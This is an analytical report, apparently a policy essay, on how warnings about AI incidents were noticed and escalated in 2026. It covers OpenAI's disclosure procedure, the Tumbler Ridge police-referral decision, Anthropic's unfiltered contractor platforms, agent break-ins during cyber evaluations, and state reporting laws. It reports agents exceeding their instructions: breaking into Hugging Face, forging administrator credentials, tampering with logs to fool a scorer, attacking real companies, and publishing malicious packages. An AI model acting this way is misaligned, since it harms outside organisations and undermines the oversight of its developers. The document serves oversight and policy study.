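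- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions were to use only local files.

None of the six did as much damage as the Hugging Face break-in, so they are near misses or close to it. Several resemble parts of what happened in July: hunting for exposed keys, using outside sites as storage, and exchanging notes through the server. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six as behavior it had observed in the previous six months, yet the earliest dates from October. If both statements are accurate, OpenAI took more than four months to notice at least one of them, and an escalation rule could not have helped until someone did.

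Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving other companies, will take longer, and Fried and Sabin report no target for them. OpenAI may issue a notice before it finishes investigating, but it can also delay details for security or legal reasons.

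Such a deadline could have helped in the spring. If someone had flagged the message board on May 26 and the deadline had run from that day, the six-day target would have fallen on June 3 and the twelve-day target on June 11, a month before the break-in. The safety and alignment teams would have had to look at the board, and OpenAI's own incident leaders could have read about it, though Hugging Face might not have read the notice or changed anything. A duty to tell outsiders can help warnings reach a company's own leaders, because somebody has to find out what happened before they can publish it.

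The targets are loosest for the most serious incidents. A case like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved several outside companies, would belong on the slowest track. OpenAI disclosed that incident one day after it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already said publicly that it had been attacked and was investigating. In the wiki case, no such victim was investigating, and OpenAI said nothing until outsiders found the posts.

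Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leadership. This is better than having no route, and it lets junior employees bypass their managers. It would not have helped the two employees who emailed top executives, since they were already contacting senior leadership. Fried and Sabin mention no route to the board or to anyone outside the company. OpenAI has a board-level Safety and Security Committee, which oversees its safety practices and helped review its plans after the incident. The August report does not say when the committee first heard about the message board.

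### What is known about how the changes have worked

There is evidence that OpenAI has adopted some of its technical measures. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it monitors everything that the model and similar ones do during internal development, including their chains of thought, and requires a model to pass an alignment test before staff can use it internally. In August the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards, at what it called significant cost, which suggests that it was not concerned only with appearances.

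It is much harder to tell how well the human part works. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often responders have paused a test under the 30-minute rule, how many alerts they dismissed, or whether any overruled employee has appealed. The six September cases show that staff can find and publish such events, but OpenAI chose the cases itself, and they predate the deadlines, so they cannot show whether it meets the deadlines. Better procedures also may not be the main thing missing. Fried and Sabin note that many security experts thought basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than the company expected, but that there were also things it could change internally.

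OpenAI plans regular automated tests of its detection tools. It could also test its staff by planting a harmless imitation of the May message board in a training run and timing how long the news takes to reach someone with the power to stop the run.

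## OpenAI's decision not to tell police about the Tumbler Ridge user

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT over conversations about gun violence, and some of its employees had wanted to alert the Canadian police. Their warning reached company leaders, unlike the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in, which apparently never reached the leaders who needed them. It stopped at the fourth step of the reporting chain, when OpenAI's leaders decided that it did not meet the company's rule for contacting police.

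### From the first flag to the second account

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the posts pointed to possible real violence and urged leaders to alert the police. The leaders declined, and OpenAI closed the account without telling anyone outside the company.

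In February, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. After OpenAI learned of the shooting, it contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that also polices much of British Columbia. Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for spotting returning banned users had missed.

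The ban enforced OpenAI's rules but did nothing about the risk that the user might shoot someone. Threat assessment experts told Mother Jones that attackers often get around such restrictions and keep refining their plans (*Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, 2026). One family's lawsuit claims that the shooter did so on the second account, Courthouse News reported. Missing that account was a separate failure, at the noticing step, and OpenAI could have called the police in June without finding it.

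### Who made the decision

OpenAI has admitted most of what happened. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that human reviewers had considered both whether the user broke the rules and whether to refer the account to police. OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty complaints that people present at the shooting filed on September 2. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the RCMP, and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. One complaint says "on information and belief" that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ratified it. Lawyers use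 that phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman on September 21. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, and it cites people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The Journal's February story, however, mentioned only "leaders."

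| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Staff reviewed the flagged account and considered telling police, but OpenAI only banned it | OpenAI admits this |
| About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged leaders to contact police | The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources |
| Investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" | The lawsuits allege this |
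| Lehane or someone under him overruled the investigators | The September 2 lawsuits allege this; OpenAI denies that Lehane was involved |
| Altman approved the decision or took part in it | The September lawsuits allege this |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision or that the investigators reported to him. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him. Company records should show who reported to whom, so a false denial on that point would be risky. But the statement Bond quotes does not mention Altman, and neither it nor O'Leary's letter identifies who made the decision.

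The accounts also differ on what the worried employees thought. The Journal wrote that they saw a potential for real-world violence. According to the lawsuit that Courthouse News described, about a dozen employees saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others." If they did, leaders either disagreed about the facts or ignored the company's own rule. Under the Journal's account, leaders may have followed the rule, and the rule itself was the problem. That explanation fits the public evidence better, though OpenAI would also prefer it.

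### Why the rule excluded this case

In June 2025 the shooting was eight months away, so it was not imminent in the ordinary sense of the word. A rule that requires imminence works for someone who announces an attack for tomorrow, but works badly for someone months from acting, when the police have the most time to intervene.

The rule also required OpenAI's staff to judge the danger from what one person had typed. According to the Journal, local police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The police apparently did not know about the chats, and OpenAI had no evident way to know about the guns. As with the cement at Macondo, each organization had a warning sign that would have meant more to the other. Only OpenAI could have brought the two signs together, because the police had no reason to ask it about the shooter.

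*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." That is plausible but far from certain. The police already had reasons to worry about this person, and what they had done was not enough. But a call would have given them a new reason to look again and eight months to do it.

### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause people and their families. Both concerns are serious. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and most who write about violence are writing fiction, asking about the news or venting. A visit from armed police to someone in a mental health crisis can end in injury.

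OpenAI had also seen users react angrily in 2025, when it disclosed that it might pass threatening conversations to the police (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). JCCF (2026), a Canadian civil liberties organization, warns that proposals to regulate AI after the shooting could bring private conversations under state surveillance. If users expect a chatbot to report them to the police, some may stop confiding in it or move to an unmonitored service, and then no one would see the warning.

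A lower threshold would also mean more work for the people who read the chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it already has to review.

### How many false referrals a lower threshold could produce

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's reviewers look at 10,000 accounts flagged for violence in one year, and that 10 of those users will go on to attempt an attack. The other 9,990 are harmless.

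Under a strict rule, reviewers refer 20 percent of the dangerous users and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. A looser rule raises those shares to 80 percent and 10 percent.

| Rule | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 50 | 1 in 26 |
| Looser | 8 | 999 | 1 in 126 |

Under the looser rule, the reviewers in this example identify six more attackers but also refer 949 more harmless people to the police, or about 158 for each additional attacker. The reviewers are fairly accurate, since they still clear 90 percent of the harmless accounts, but they make many false referrals because attackers are so rare.

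Whether that is too many depends on what police do after a referral. If they visit everyone referred, a thousand visits to find eight dangerous people will frighten many families and take up a lot of police time. But police could first check their own records. Suppose half of the dangerous users and 2 percent of the harmless ones have a history of weapons seizures or violence. About 24 of the 1,007 people referred would then have such a history, and 4 of those 24 would be dangerous. Police could visit those 24 and handle the rest more lightly. The company would still have given police the private conversations of 999 harmless people.

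The Tumbler Ridge account was probably unusual among flagged accounts, though. About a dozen employees argued over it, and a small team can give few accounts that much attention. A rule that let investigators refer any case they thought credible, even if the threat was not imminent or executives disagreed, would therefore add far fewer false referrals than the looser rule in the example. It would also have covered this case, if the lawsuits are right about what the investigators recommended.

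The June decision is hard to judge without knowing how many other users OpenAI's staff debated and decided not to report. If there were five, the leaders made a bad mistake with a rare and alarming case. The decision looks more reasonable if there were five hundred and the rest hurt nobody, because staff could not have known which one would become a killer.

### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa in late February. O'Leary then wrote in a letter that the company had made its criteria for referring accounts to police more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection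 of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

O'Leary dated some of this work to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have begun loosening its criteria before the shooting. If the new criteria were in use by then, applying them to accounts banned earlier in 2025 might have led someone to look at this account again. The letter does not mention such a review. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that on March 5 Solomon asked Altman to review every message the company had flagged in the past year.

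In an open letter dated April 23, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient." The letter did not mention the employees who had wanted to call the police.

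In *Our commitment to community safety*, published on April 28, 2026, OpenAI says it notifies police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." This is nearly the same standard as before and keeps the word "imminent," but OpenAI has changed the evidence reviewers can accept for meeting it. A reviewer who takes "imminent" literally could still decide not to report someone planning an attack for next year.

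OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that it gave no breakdown. To judge whether the new criteria work better, outsiders would also need to know how many cases staff considered and rejected, and how often police found a real threat. OpenAI plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027.

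OpenAI already reports child sexual exploitation on a much larger scale than violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report sexual abuse images of children when they find them, and software can match many of these against known images. Deciding whether a teenager's description of a shooting is a plan takes more judgment, so a legal duty to report violence would be harder to write and to follow.

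### Canadian law and the court cases

All of OpenAI's changes are voluntary. In April, The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reported that no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats they found. Canada does not appear to have passed one by early December. Eby has called for a single national threshold. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want the government to bring chatbots under a new version of a bill designed for social media. The experts in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* urged caution about a new law.

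A legal duty to report would take part of the decision away from executives who have a commercial interest in it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody checks these safety systems except the companies that profit from the technology. But a law that punished companies only for failing to report would push them to report almost everything, and the police would have to work out which reports were serious.

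In September OpenAI asked the American court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province nevertheless chose to sue in California. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

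On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to let OpenAI keep the conversations entirely secret. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Altman had cited the RCMP's continuing investigation and US and Canadian privacy laws. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that British Columbia opposed it. She allowed redactions only for weapon-making instructions and references to other people, and ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on December 8. She postponed deciding whether to make the complete logs public. If they are released, outsiders will be able to judge how alarming the June 2025 conversations were. No court had yet decided whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone.

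## Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic and AI incidents seen only in part by each company

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters Anthropic relied on to stop its Claude models from helping people build chemical and biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chatted with the models. Employees at OpenAI argued about what to do after an automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, but nobody at Anthropic had such an argument about the contractors' conversations because the system that should have flagged them was off. In several other incidents in 2026, each company saw only some of the warning signs and did not know that other companies were looking at the same event.

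### How the filters came to be off

AI developers pay large numbers of people on human-feedback platforms to talk to their models and judge the answers, and use the results in training. Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safeguards on these platforms in a risk report on August 14, 2026, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes in detail. In May 2025 Anthropic had begun protecting its models with classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. But traffic from the platforms carried a software flag intended only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. As a result, a dangerous conversation "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms," and anyone looking for one later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

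About 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges on these platforms. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the attackers it worries about. It wrote that before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor as a red-teamer, someone who tries to provoke a model into harmful answers.

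Anthropic could check whether the filters were running, and the vendors knew whom they had hired. The vendors probably could not tell that the filters were off, and may not have known that their own hiring checks were the main protection left.

### Why nobody noticed

A missing filter is hard to notice because everything appears to work slightly better than usual, whereas a filter that blocks too much annoys people, who then complain. The reporting chain therefore fails at its first step, noticing the problem.

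The red-teamers were best placed to notice the gap, since their job was to ask dangerous questions. But a model can refuse a question without any filter, and a contractor who has never heard of the filter has no reason to report that it is missing. Anthropic's own teams used the same infrastructure and could also have noticed. In its previous risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open, the company "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface," so probably no one had the job of checking them.

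Someone could also have noticed the silence. When Anthropic finally searched the transcripts, it flagged 1,197 of them as high risk, or about 3.6 for each day of the gap. If a working filter had raised alarms at that rate, and at random times, the chance of hearing nothing for n days would have been

e^(−3.6n),

which is about 3 percent for one day and 1 in 50,000 for three. The real alarms would have come in clusters, because many of these transcripts came from organized red-teaming exercises, and the classifiers might have flagged different conversations. Even so, a month without a single alarm from tens of thousands of people should have looked suspicious to anyone who was counting.

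A more direct check is to send a harmless imitation of a dangerous request through every platform each day and raise an alarm if nothing blocks it. The relief-valve light that misled operators at Three Mile Island had no such check.

The Next Web's account does not explain how Anthropic found the gap, or whom it told in the four months before it published. It also describes a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had been using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. This access had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Both problems ended in the same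 month, so the investigation of this tip may also have exposed the missing filters, though this is a guess.

### What Anthropic concluded about harm

Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed during the affected period. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both innocent and dangerous uses. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

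This is reasonable evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. By Anthropic's reasoning, such a person would have tried for a red-teaming job, where dangerous questions look like ordinary work. Staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. If 35 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20.

Anthropic also wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us," and it now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought unknown issues were the right thing to worry about, because such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect many conversations. Given what had happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, he was less convinced by its argument that it would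 notice if its models misbehaved badly.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their evidence

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure earlier that week. The company had found the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools. It knew the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was a company's hosted model or one that anyone can download, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

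OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a worried customer asking about its own data. Both companies already had relevant records. OpenAI's agents had left traces throughout OpenAI's research systems, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server, though it is unclear when anyone at Hugging Face recognized it.

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered on July 20 that their incidents were connected. While investigating the previous day's alert on its own network, OpenAI had preserved files from an account on an outside storage platform, which it calls only "Organization 1." Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and, as a routine courtesy, told Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them.

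The matching credentials were not quite proof, because other credentials used in the attack had been exposed on the internet, and two unrelated intruders could in principle have found the same ones. But Hugging Face had also seen OpenAI's server address and the same storage account, and it was very improbable that all three would match by coincidence.

Other companies were in a position to see parts of the attack as well:

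| Organization | What it was in a position to see | What it could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Stolen credentials, commands running on its servers, the storage account | Whose agents they were |
| OpenAI | Its agents' activity and, from July 19, an alert on its own network | That the alert had anything to do with Hugging Face, until July 20 |
| The storage platform | One user's account receiving credentials and attack code from July 9 to 13 | Who was using it, or what for |
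| Modal, a cloud host | Traffic from a customer's container, the isolated space in which the customer's software ran | That an AI agent was relaying an attack through it |
| Modal's customer | Commands inside that container, if it kept logs | Where the intruder came from |

The customer was running a public copy of CyberGym, another hacking test for AI models, without a password. An OpenAI agent took control of the container and used it to reach Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that the isolation between its customers had held, which was what it could check best. To Modal, the traffic would have looked like one customer's software behaving oddly.

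The companies might have found the match three days sooner if Hugging Face had given each customer who called a list of the addresses and accounts it had seen, if OpenAI's caller had passed the list to the security team, and if someone at OpenAI had searched its records for them. The break-in was over by July 17, so finding the match sooner would only have shortened the investigation and perhaps reduced the damage the agents did to OpenAI's own network on July 19.

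### Incidents at outside evaluators

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. All three incidents involved tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

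In one incident, a fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the package after about an hour, so PyPI detected part of the incident as it happened, but presumably could not tell that a safety test had caused it.

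The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April and went undetected for about three months, although the evidence was in Anthropic's transcripts. In four runs, the model wrote that its target was real but continued. Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. On September 2, he complained that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question.

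The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic (2026) later reported. Staff discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for METR to investigate. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, but it now thinks the models were biased toward that belief and sometimes reckless. Notifying the people affected early is useful even if the explanation they receive is later found to be wrong.

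Meta's case suggests that one problem at a shared evaluator can affect several developers. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters story, Meta attributed its incident to a mistake by the evaluator Irregular that had given a model internet access. Irregular said it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* quotes unnamed people who said the model had made changes inside the other company's systems. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to August 5.

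Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on July 27. From that day, Irregular had reason to check the tests it had built for other developers, a check no single developer could have made. It is not publicly known whether Irregular then warned Meta or Meta found the incident itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did notice its own incident. AISI (2026) reports that on July 28 its security team saw unusual amounts of data leaving its research systems and contained the problem within about an hour. Agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute knows of none that succeeded, according to its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026). It had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them what they were forbidden to do with it. The institute briefed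 the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities the same day, Out-Law News reported.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | Days | Its own security monitoring |
| Contractors' access to Anthropic's models | Someone outside Anthropic | Several weeks | Not public |
| Anthropic's first three test incidents | Anthropic | Up to about three months | OpenAI's disclosure |
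| Anthropic's January incident | Anthropic | About seven months | Preparing records for METR |
| Meta's test incident | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| AI Security Institute tests | The institute | Up to three days | Unusual outgoing data |

The institute and Hugging Face were quick because someone was watching the network while the agents were active. The institute also had an advantage that Anthropic lacked in April, because OpenAI had disclosed its incident a week earlier and given security teams everywhere reason to be alert. Something outside the company prompted both of Anthropic's test discoveries. This is an argument for publishing incidents promptly, since one developer learned where to look from another's disclosure.

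### What a contract can require

A company usually learns what its suppliers know only if the contract makes them tell it. BP, for example, did not get all of Halliburton's failed cement tests before the Macondo blowout. The US Defense Department has dealt with a version of this problem for more than a decade, through a standard clause in contracts that involve sensitive but unclassified military information. The clause works like this:

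- A contractor that discovers a cyber incident must check its systems for signs of what the intruder reached, and report to the department within 72 hours through a set channel. The definition includes potential harm, so the contractor cannot wait until it is certain.
- It must preserve copies of the affected systems and the relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days after the report, so that the department can ask to examine them.
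- It must put the same clause into subcontracts that involve the protected information. A subcontractor reports directly to the department and gives the company above it the report's reference number.

The Defense Department's rules add that a report is not by itself evidence of poor security. This should make contractors less afraid to report.

A 72-hour deadline would have changed little in July. OpenAI notified Hugging Face roughly a day after its alert. Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts on Thursday, July 23, identified all three incidents on Friday, and notified Irregular and the affected organizations on Monday. Anthropic would have missed the deadline by about a day if the 72 hours were counted from Thursday, but could have just met it if they were counted from Friday. A contract should therefore specify whether the 72 hours start with a suspicion or a confirmed incident.

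The long delays came before anyone knew there was anything to report. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows of an incident, and that Anthropic's search shows how expensive finding out can be. A reporting deadline without a duty to look for incidents can even reward a supplier for not looking, much as General Motors could delay its duty to notify regulators by delaying a decision. A useful contract would specify who reviews the logs and how often.

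It would also need a longer retention period than the defense clause. That clause's 90 days start with the report, so it doesn't help if the logs were gone before anyone found the incident. Anthropic could investigate the January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. An evaluator that deleted its network logs after 90 days would have had no January logs to compare with them.

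Another weakness of the defense clause as a template for AI testing is that it sends information up to one customer, while an evaluator such as Irregular works for several competing developers. A confidentiality term, which any developer would want for an unreleased model, might stop the evaluator from warning the other developers about a shared fault. The contract would have to let the evaluator disclose the fault without saying whose model exposed it.

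A named contact is the easiest of these terms to add, and it could have helped on July 17. If the security staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face had known whom to call at the other company, the first conversation might have been between two people investigating intrusions. But contracts cannot cover everyone. The organizations that Claude broke into had no agreement with Anthropic or Irregular, and Anthropic had still not managed to contact one of them when it published its account.

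### What AI companies have asked of their suppliers

None of the developers appears to have published its contract with Irregular or with the vendors that supply its contractors. European privacy law requires a company that handles personal data for another company to tell that company about a breach without undue delay, but a missing weapons filter or an agent with unexpected internet access may not involve personal data.

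Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, gives the most detailed public terms. Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, tests should run without internet access, and the evaluator should verify this before each test. The evaluator should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and should confirm that the task can be solved, because agents given impossible tasks tend to look for solutions outside the test environment. The evaluator should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it has no access. A monitor should watch each run and, if the model goes out of bounds, end the test and alert a human.

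These practices deal mainly with preventing and noticing incidents, which is where things went wrong in July. The published list includes no deadline for telling Anthropic once the monitor has alerted someone at the evaluator, no required period for keeping logs, and no statement of whether the evaluator's own suppliers have the same duties. The private contracts may cover these points. The practices also apply only to cybersecurity work, so they would not have helped with the 50,000 contractors on the feedback platforms.

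Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further in one respect, because it allows the company's employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators, who also get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. An evaluator or a data-labeling vendor could have a similar right before anything goes wrong, so that a worker who notices something strange can mention it without first checking whether a confidentiality agreement forbids it.

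## State and European reporting laws and the question of what counts as an incident

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so several governments now require frontier AI developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California was the only U.S. state with such a law in force. On August 10, an official from the state's emergency services office told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

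A legal definition also affects what employees escalate. Someone who sees odd behavior in a test compares it with the categories in the company's procedures, which companies write partly to comply with the law. If the event fits a category, it goes to someone who must decide what to do about it. Otherwise it usually goes to whoever repairs the equipment, who closes the case once the equipment works again. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was outside the class of parts whose faults staff had to report, and in July OpenAI's responders repaired the server the agents had crashed without learning what the agents had been using it for. Nobody appears to have measured how strongly legal definitions affect escalation at AI developers, but these cases suggest the effect could be large.

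### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
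- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the developer has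 released it.

These definitions leave out a great deal. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until someone was hurt. Anthropic's contractor platforms went eleven months without weapons filters, and that would not qualify either, because the company found no resulting harm and no model had deceived anyone.

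The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adopt the same four categories but differ on deadlines and penalties. The Illinois penalties below come from a version of the bill that preceded the final act.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that it did | Learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that it occurred |
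| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

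All three states also require a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations even if the laws had existed in June 2025, because a user planning a shooting fits none of the four categories of critical safety incident.

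The fines are small for the companies that face them. They apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so California's maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under these provisions.

The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress could still override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become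 law by early December 2026.

### Did California law require a report about Hugging Face?

The legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the shared definition to the break-in in July, about a month before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings. The first three categories did not apply because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the researchers examined each element of the fourth.

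**Deception of the developer.** Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks. In July, outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The August reports largely settled whether the agents had used deception to get past OpenAI's controls. Greenblatt writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats, including by attempting to tamper with logs. OpenAI reports that on July 13 agents obtained a signing key from its shared software server and used it to forge administrator credentials. Forging credentials is a deceptive technique on almost any reading, and the agents did it to get past OpenAI's access controls.

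The law refers to "deceptive techniques" and does not mention intent. This weakens an objection OpenAI could make, that deception requires an intention to mislead, which is hard to prove about software. The attempts to fool the scorer are weaker evidence than the forged credentials because a test scorer may not count as "controls or monitoring."

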